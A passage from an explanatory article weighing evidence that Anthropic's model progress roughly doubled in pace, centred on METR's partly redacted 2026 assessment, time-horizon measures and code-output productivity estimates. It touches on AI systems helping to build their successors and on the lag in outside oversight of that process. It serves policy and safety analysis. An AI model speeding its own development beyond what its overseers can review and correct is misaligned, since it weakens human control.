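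The autumn system cards gave lower figures, at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, but this doesn't mean that progress slowed after August. The Opus figure was a minimum, and METR had derived its 1.97 from a different indicator. The Haiku figure left out some recent internal models, and Mowshowitz says the later figure rose to about 1.9 because it included them.

### A step or a new trend

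The longest-running dispute over these numbers is whether Mythos Preview began a faster trend or was a one-off step, after which models improved at the old rate from a higher level. The two are hard to tell apart at first. In the invented example, suppose progress stays at 16 points a year, but one unusually large model adds 8 points just after month 18. By month 24, the best score is 124 + 8 + 8 = 140, and the factor is again 2. As more models arrive, the factor falls to 1.5 by month 30 and 1.3 by month 36. If the rate had doubled for good, it would have stayed at 2.

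In spring there were good reasons to think the acceleration was a one-time step. Todd pointed out that it depended on a single model and might be a fluke. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested that it was about five times larger, and no company can increase the size of its models that much every few months. Anthropic had also been behind its competitors on Epoch AI's index and may have just caught up. When other analysts converted the AECI scores to the public scale, Mythos Preview appeared to be on the trend for the whole field. Anthropic also calculated that Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

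In July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 162.1 points, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 161. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 5* that it was the first Opus model to reach the Mythos trend line. If scores had jumped only because Anthropic built a much larger model, it would be hard to explain why a model at half the price could match it. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 did not cross the acceleration threshold. The August risk report also gave the sceptics some support, because it described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that was only 1.5 points further on, which Mowshowitz's commentary equates to about a month of progress. There was no second jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

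By November, Mowshowitz accepted that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step in April, but he thought the internal scores of the unreleased models ruled it out. If Mythos Preview had been only a single step, the factor should have been shrinking by the autumn. Instead, the estimates rose when METR added the newest models, which makes a lasting change of pace the better explanation. This conclusion still depends on a small number of unreleased models that outsiders cannot test.

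### Chosen, trained-for and exhausted tests

An index measures progress only on the tests that go into it. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI applied a modified version of its method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. On the converted general index, Mythos Preview was roughly on trend.

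Developers may also train their models for the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming. Computers can check the answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The fourth measure used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML continued in a straight line. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration might therefore be less general than it appears, although it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

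Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are private, so their questions are less likely to leak into training data. But Anthropic both picks the tests and trains the models, so it can train for its own tests without meaning to. Comparing it with other developers doesn't settle whether this has happened. METR's estimate is lower when it includes all developers' models, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

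Todd's favourite check is revenue, because it is harder to game than a test. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's increasing share of the total can explain this acceleration. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate would rise even if neither company was growing faster than before.

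Fewer tests are also hard enough to measure the newest models. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140, improving from 140 to 145 raises a model's score from 50 to 73 per cent, but improving from 160 to 165 raises it only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were already too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the error in its score. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of its usual 25.

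Adding tests improves measurement only if some of them are hard for the model. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, but METR still interviewed a member of staff, sent the company a questionnaire and ran several tasks of its own. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The resulting error can go in either direction, so saturated tests make a precise factor less reliable but do not suggest that the true factor is lower.

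### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure uses a more concrete unit, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

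METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and hires professionals to attempt most of them. It measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A stricter version uses 80 per cent. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14 hours at 50 per cent reliability but only about one hour at 80 per cent.

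Time horizons have grown exponentially, so the natural measure of pace is their doubling time. If it fell from 180 days to 90, the acceleration factor would be 2. In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the measure with more tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the new version, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. The models had not changed, but the new tasks lowered METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. Revising the test alone therefore made progress look about 22 per cent faster (109 ÷ 89 = 1.22), a sizeable part of the gap between acceleration factors of 1.5 and 2.

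Time horizons and the AECI tend to move together. To predict horizons, abstatisticalconsulting fitted a straight line between AECI scores and the logarithm of the time horizon. If that relationship holds, a steady rise in AECI scores corresponds to a constant doubling time for horizons, and a rise twice as fast would cut that doubling time from 89 days to about 45. Todd used the correlation to predict a horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview at 50 per cent reliability. METR could not properly check this because very few of its tasks take longer than 16 hours. When it added an early version of the model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 89-day figure therefore describes the trend before the Mythos models and can't show whether they changed it.

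### Well-specified tasks and open-ended work

Another weakness of both time horizons and capability indices is that they mostly use clearly stated problems with checkable answers, which real research seldom offers. METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

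Todd thinks a narrower measure may be the right one for tracking AI research in particular. He considers agentic coding more important than mathematics for starting a feedback loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index more closely than Epoch AI's. Coding is a large part of a laboratory's work, and automating it could speed up research even if models remained poor at choosing what to study. But if open-ended abilities were improving more slowly, a doubling on well-specified tasks would overstate the general pace of progress, which is what the threshold concerns.

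Nobody has yet published a long enough series of scores on open-ended work to calculate a rate of progress. METR's September tests of Mythos 5.1 included one such task, called Sunlight, which requires an agent to carry out a research project and write a report on it. To measure the pace of progress with Sunlight, METR would need comparable results from several generations of models, including those from before AI contributed much to research.

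## What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest outside evidence on Anthropic's pace. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was the main reason. METR saw far more than outsiders usually do, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version.

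### How METR carried out the investigation

Anthropic invited METR to look at its data while preparing to sell shares, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny puts the team at about two and a half full-time people, so the investigation took roughly half a year of one person's work. The team interviewed about 15 employees and spent much of the rest of its time on internal data.

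METR called its access "unprecedented", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic showed METR measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and from reinforcement learning, as well as training compute figures. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny also lists headcount and AI usage data, and Lorica lists employee surveys.

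METR could use these records to test explanations that outsiders can only guess at. The compute figures would show whether Anthropic had simply trained its models on more hardware, and headcount would show whether it had hired many more researchers. The scores of unreleased models would show whether progress had stayed fast after the jump with Mythos Preview in April.

Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't test them on its own tasks and had to rely on Anthropic's scores. This is a significant limitation because the case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on those models.

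Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although Brinsa says that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Midway through the work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so Anthropic had no unwelcome finding to suppress. But METR could not verify what share of its compute Anthropic devotes to safety.

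METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. It mostly used Anthropic's tokens to analyse data for the assessment. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

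METR's need for access probably threatens its independence more than money does. Anthropic's October post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR meets both conditions, but it can't do this kind of research unless companies let it in. It criticised the redactions even though it acknowledged that it could lose access in future as a result. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team saw one because it was looking for one.

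### The estimates of the pace

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani describe the result as twice the pace of a year earlier, but METR's baseline was the average pace over about 19 months. METR published several quite different figures for the acceleration factor.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index |
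| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | The same index under different assumptions |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | Adds the models of Anthropic's competitors |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR | Benchmarks together with other evidence, much of it redacted |

The interval around the main benchmark figure understates how wrong the figure might be. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to build the index.

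Those decisions matter more than the errors in the scores. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on, among other things, how it assumed the difficulty of tasks was distributed. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 50 to 75 per cent. That takes only a small gain in ability if the questions are all about equally hard, but a much larger one if they range from easy to extremely hard. The newest models' scores are informative mainly on the hardest benchmarks, so an assumption that stretches the top of the scale can make recent progress look faster without changing the earlier slope much.

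METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores don't show whether Anthropic sped up by a tenth or almost tripled its pace. Even the lowest result is above 1, which suggests some acceleration, but establishing a doubling would require other evidence as well.

When METR included all developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. If the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, the company has improved less than the chart suggests, and the main estimate of 1.9 is too high. But if competitors tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, their scores overstate what those models can do, and 1.4 is the misleading figure. Anthropic may also have been catching up, as Todd suggested in the spring. In that case its models did improve faster than before, but partly by making gains that other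 companies had already made.

Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 raises a similar problem. In METR's main analysis, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate was actually 18, the factor would be 29 ÷ 18, or 1.6. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. It also gave reasons the true figure might be higher, including that automation might be closer than it had judged.

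#### A jump and a faster trend together

A user of the online forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), made one of the more useful criticisms in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay redrew METR's chart without its trend lines, concerned that they biased readers towards one interpretation. METR had argued against the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. dprkay accepted this, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the scores quite well.

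On that reading, Anthropic has sped up permanently, but by less than METR's main figure suggests. The jump raises the average for the past year but does not recur, so extending the 1.9 trend into next year would predict too much progress. More scores from newer models should show which slope is right.

The chart has few unreleased models so far, and some may not be independent data points. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and took them to be different versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differ from those of their public counterparts by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, these two models provide little evidence about whether Anthropic's next generation will continue the trend.

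#### METR's overall judgement

Most of the METR team thought it likely that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous. Its members drew on the index and also on evidence that Anthropic would not let them publish. Cotra describes a wide range of this evidence as supporting an acceleration.

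METR's judgement gives some indication of what the redacted measurements showed. The published analyses include several figures well below 2, so METR would presumably have settled on a number lower than its main benchmark estimate if the redacted measurements had pointed to a much slower pace. METR must have thought they broadly agreed with that estimate. Its range of unsurprising values, 1.3 to 3, is almost as wide as the range from the benchmarks alone, so the redacted measurements did not make it much more certain.

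### How much of the speed-up METR credits to AI

To decide whether AI was responsible, METR first considered a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. METR confidently ruled this out, so the extra progress must have come from better software, but this doesn't explain what made the software improve faster.

AI is one possible cause. One researcher said in an interview that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each would have taken a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. But another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, even though they work with the models every day and can see evidence that outsiders can't.

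Research may also have become easier for a time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent acceleration came from gains that reinforcement learning made available, rather than from more research effort. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

METR guessed that by October 2026 AI had come to account for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but described this estimate as substantially uncertain.

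The 80 per cent figure is METR's judgement of AI's share of the "current" acceleration, in October 2026, and does not apply to the whole rise in scores since October 2025. The index gives an average over that year, during which, by METR's account, AI's share was growing. If the share had risen steadily from 20 to 80 per cent, for example, AI would have caused only about half of the year's extra progress.

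*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined the guess with METR's overall estimate and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This matches dividing the acceleration multiplicatively, which gives 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. Taking 80 per cent of the extra progress instead gives 1.8, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in both inputs.

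METR's attribution to AI also requires that whatever sped up research in late 2025 faded, or at least stopped adding much, while AI's contribution grew to replace it. The benchmark scores would look the same if hiring or a new training method had kept the pace up throughout, so METR needed other evidence to tell these cases apart. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

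The AI mostly helps people with their work. METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, but researchers reported "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. METR's 80 per cent is therefore a guess about how much slower Anthropic's researchers would be without their AI tools, not the share of the research that AI does.

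#### The compute that runs experiments

The most detailed objection to the 80 per cent figure concerns research compute, which researchers use to run the smaller experiments that show which ideas are worth using. This is separate from the training compute that produces the finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Researchers who can write many more experiments need more computers to run them.

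Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Suppose that AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company also doubles its research compute, beyond any growth needed to sustain the old pace. Progress then doubles, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. The extra labour alone would have raised it by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46, so on this calculation labour accounts for 46 per cent of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50 per cent once research compute is included, and says this conclusion does not depend on the exact equation.

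METR's finding about training compute does not refute this objection, because a company could greatly expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. But Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, not from records of what it did. Davidson assumes the opposite, that growth in labour has accelerated but growth in compute has not. The check that Anthropic dropped might have helped settle this, since METR would have learned how much compute went to work on capabilities.

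Even if Anthropic did buy the extra computers, the whole increase may still be an effect of AI. If the company bought them only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. Tadepalli's lower figure is the right one for how much faster research would have become with a fixed amount of compute. That matters to a government that wants to slow the process down, and Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

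For Anthropic's own threshold, the dispute changes little, because a little under half would still be a substantial part of a doubling.

### No clear bottleneck over the next year

METR also looked for anything that might soon stop progress from speeding up further. It found no clear bottleneck over the next year and no strong sign of diminishing returns. At twice the earlier pace, that year would include as much progress as about two years did before.

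Compute for experiments is the most obvious potential bottleneck. If AI enables researchers to prepare ten times as many experiments but the company can run only twice as many, most of them will have to wait. Davidson says he has seen economists endorse a strong version of this view, in which progress can go no faster than the scarcest input allows. AI would then make researchers much more productive without speeding up model progress much.

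Davidson thinks METR's results rule out that strong version, because progress has already roughly doubled while, in his view, only labour was growing faster. His argument fails if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased its research compute as well, because then nobody has yet tested what happens when one of the two inputs runs short.

Davidson thinks a shortage of compute is more likely to start slowing progress later, as labour grows further ahead of compute. METR's finding covers only one year, so it does not rule this out. He also mentions improvements to algorithms that researchers can discover or use only when they train larger models. If much of the progress in software depends on scale in this way, faster research would soon have to wait for bigger computers. Davidson treats the fact that METR foresaw no bottleneck as evidence against this.

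The strength of that evidence depends on how METR looked for bottlenecks, and the public knows very little about that. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Examining every stage of training and finding spare capacity would be stronger evidence than mainly asking researchers whether they expected trouble, since people often notice a constraint only once they run into it. METR had interviews, compute data and forecasts, which suggests it did more than ask researchers what they expected, but readers can't tell how far each source supported the conclusion.

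### What Anthropic removed

The terms of the investigation let Anthropic redact anything not already public, and METR could not overrule it. METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and say whether its findings depended on them. It could also state its highest-level conclusions freely, and Brinsa reports that it had sole control over its methods and conclusions. But METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

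METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what Anthropic withheld:

- key intermediate measures;
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better software;
- details of bottlenecks;
- details of forecasts.

Some of the redactions were hard even to describe, METR explained, because a clear description would have revealed the secret.

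Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had already said in its October post that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, including details of compute and training. It said it would instead show such material to outside evaluators and have them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public.

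Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for applying its safety policy, then wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

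This is a better reason than companies usually have for secrecy. If AI research is speeding up dangerously, explaining how one laboratory did it could make matters worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell which purpose a given one serves. The argument is also stronger for some material than for others. A measurement showing which training method brought the largest gains could be valuable to a competitor, whereas an account of why METR credits AI with 80 per cent and not 50 might give away much less. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it.

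#### What readers can still check

The redactions weaken some of METR's conclusions more than others. For the pace of progress, the public has the index, the interval, the alternative results and a chart that people like dprkay can redraw. Even without METR's private evidence, these support the conclusion that progress has accelerated, though by an uncertain amount.

The attribution to AI is less well supported. Readers have METR's statement about training compute, a few remarks from interviews and some informal polls in which staff estimated their own productivity, which METR itself treated as very loose evidence. Readers could reasonably conclude from these that AI was helping a good deal, but not that it was responsible for 80 per cent of the acceleration. The finding on bottlenecks rests almost entirely on METR's word.

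METR's findings deserve some weight because its staff examined the material for eleven weeks, reported results that did not reflect well on Anthropic's public statements, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish's agreement adds a little more because he has seen the evidence, but he is not an independent check on his own company.

Mowshowitz goes further and reads METR as implying that it was allowed to make only part of its argument publicly, and that the redacted material makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR's own description is more guarded. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it meant. Seeing all the evidence might therefore leave a reader better informed but no more convinced.

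Cotra had objected to this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which argued that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She thought it was premature to talk of outside parties "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because the companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because other accountants know what the certificate means. But there is no agreed way to calculate what share of a laboratory's progress is due to AI, so readers can judge METR's figure only by the reasoning behind it, and Anthropic removed most of that reasoning.

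METR can answer that the realistic alternative was less information. Without the investigation, the public would have had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own statements about its pace, such as the estimates in its autumn system cards and the warning to investors. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he was willing to accept them if they were necessary to get the report.

Brinsa mainly objects to the timing. He argues that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. The public learned on 5 November that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the warning line, a delay of about 16 weeks. At twice the old pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it previously did in about seven months.

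Mowshowitz wanted Congress to obtain the full report and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. He also wanted legislators to ask what the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, really think about the acceleration. Legislators could then examine the evidence for the 80 per cent figure and the missing analysis of bottlenecks without Anthropic having to reveal either to its competitors.

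## Faster researchers and faster progress are different things

Most figures Anthropic publishes about AI's effect on its research describe how its staff work, not how quickly its models improve. In the third quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish report on the amended S-1. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right, because there are many steps between writing code and improving a model.

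The volume of code reaching the company's codebase, the time AI saves on a particular task, labour uplift and the rate of capability progress are four different quantities. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, gives an example of time saved on a task. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours, when it would normally have taken two to three days. Labour uplift covers a person's whole job, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try next. The rate of capability progress depends on labour, compute and how hard the next improvement is to find.

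| Quantity | Example from Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | More than 45 times the 2024 average per engineer, July to September 2026 | Europa Press |
| Time saved on a task | Two hours instead of two to three days, on one debugging job | Anthropic |
| Labour uplift | About 4, the median estimate of research staff in March 2026 | Anthropic |
| Rate of capability progress | About 2, October 2026 | METR |

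### What the code figures measure

Before Anthropic launched Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent. Anthropic reported in the S-1/A of 2 November that Claude's share of code contributions in September was above 90 per cent.

The share depends heavily on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders had already claimed 90 per cent or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. In late 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put Claude's share at about half of merged code. Claude's share was probably closer to 90 per cent of all useful code, including scripts run only once. The June figure may be too low, because Anthropic can't trace everything Claude writes,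 and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include files generated by other software.

Even an exact figure for Claude's share of the code would not measure speed. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 10 while Claude writes the other 90, Claude's share is 90 per cent but the total is still 100 lines a day.

The amount of code each engineer merges is more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. It climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity, not quality.

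The later figure of 45 is harder to interpret. On the June essay's chart, code volume rose from 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter to 8 times in the second, a gain of about 40 per cent. To reach 45 times, it would then have had to grow more than fivefold in the third quarter. Newer models may have quickly changed how engineers work, or Anthropic may have counted more kinds of code in the filing.

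The line count may include a lot of bulky or automatically generated code, because the number of commits (the separate batches of changes that engineers submit) has grown much less. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of an Anthropic study, gives a 5.1-fold increase in commits per engineer since December 2025. Lines per engineer rose 18-fold, from about 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 45 times. If the figures are comparable, the average commit has become more than three times as long.

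The other reason is the code that Anthropic does not credit to Claude. If that is 10 per cent of a volume that has grown 45-fold, it is 4.5 times all the code an engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more by hand, and one employee quoted in the June essay had written no code for about five months. Either Claude's true share is well above 90 per cent, or other software generates much of the rest.

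### More agents and busier people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The Korean summary gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation. These ratios measure how much work people delegate, but an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's.

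The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Those who adopted them later added much more code, and engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. This is some evidence that the extra code is not just rubbish. But the engineers did not adopt agents at random, as the study acknowledges. Someone who starts using agents at the beginning of a large programming project would have produced more code anyway. Code can also be kept without helping to build a better model, especially if it belongs to a commercial product.

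Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, interactive sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead gives this figure as the share of delays caused by waiting for people. Managing agents grew from 10 to 22 per cent of the work, and the median employee spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

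### From a faster task to a faster job

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week coding and half on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the week's work takes 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of a week. The whole job is then about 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ 0.55). Making the coding a hundred times faster would raise this only to 1.98, and even instant coding could not raise it above 2.

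The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Speeding up the other half of the researcher's work would therefore help far more than making coding even faster. If AI doubled the speed of that half too, the week's tasks would take 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 of a week, and the job would go 3.3 times faster. Anthropic had already hit such a limit by June, when its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it.

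Time savings are also misleading when AI makes a task so easy that people do it for the first time. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not save anyone four years. The fixes were worth something to the company, but presumably less than four years of an engineer's work.

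A small study, published as a note by METR (2026), ran into the same difficulty. A METR researcher examined 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of the organization's technical staff had run in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared that with the time people had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. The researcher treated these figures as a soft upper bound and believed true productivity gains were substantially lower.

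### Thomas Kwa's estimate from code output

In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold increase in code to estimate how much AI had raised the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled it. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

In his simplest model, research output is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5. The exponents are 0.5 because he assumes researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If they now produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, their research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

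This exceeds the limit of 2 in the earlier example because researchers in Kwa's model can change how they work. When code takes less effort to write, they can substitute it for other work, for instance by running several quick experiments instead of reasoning at length about which one to run. In the earlier example, they kept doing the same tasks in the same proportions.

Nobody knows how well code can replace other research work, so Kwa tried a range of assumptions. His equations give these results for an eightfold increase in code:

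| How easily code replaces other work | Increase in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

Elasticity here measures how readily researchers can substitute code for other work. It hardly changes the uplift because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which leaves them plenty of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller increase in speed would explain the extra code.

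Kwa could also rule out the extreme case in which research always needs code and other work in a fixed proportion. In that case, researchers could at most double both, by spending all their time on the other work while AI did the coding instantly, so they would have no reason to produce eight times as much code.

The newer 45-fold figure gives a less stable answer. In the same model, it implies an uplift of 3.7, 6.7 or 12, depending on which of the three elasticities is right. An uplift of 3.7 would require coding to have become about 550 times faster, which is hard to believe, but 6.7 and 12 are still far apart.

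#### Why the extra code may be worth less

Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, but AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial of AI tools, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. They wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in lines by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in useful code, which lowers the uplift to 2.1.

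Kwa replied that wordiness cannot explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and rose to eight times the old level within two quarters. Newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones. His answer is reasonable, although he conceded that people too busy to read their code may also let it grow longer.

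People also use AI to write code they would never have thought worth writing by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought a doubling of researchers' output was plausible but objected to relying so much on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

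Commenters raised related objections. One thought most of the new code was probably for products such as Claude Code. Such code can bring in customers without speeding up research. Engineers may also produce more code because it is an easy way to look productive, although Anthropic says it doesn't reward them for it. Another commenter, who builds software with agents, said good product ideas had become the main constraint. Their team could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

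A third reader questioned the assumption that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Kwa infers from the large amount of code people write that code is a reasonably good substitute for other work, but it could equally be a poor substitute that people write too much of. Kwa accepts that people may write too much code because working with AI is convenient or fun.

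He ended with a central estimate of about 2.5. It could be too low, because he assumed that AI helped only with code. Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting how its researchers divide their time and separating research code from product code. One commenter also proposed a simple test of wordiness, in which a model deletes every unnecessary line from samples written by people and by AI to compare how much remains.

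### What people report about their own speed

Asking staff how much AI helps them avoids the problem of valuing code, but people can badly misjudge their own productivity. In 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

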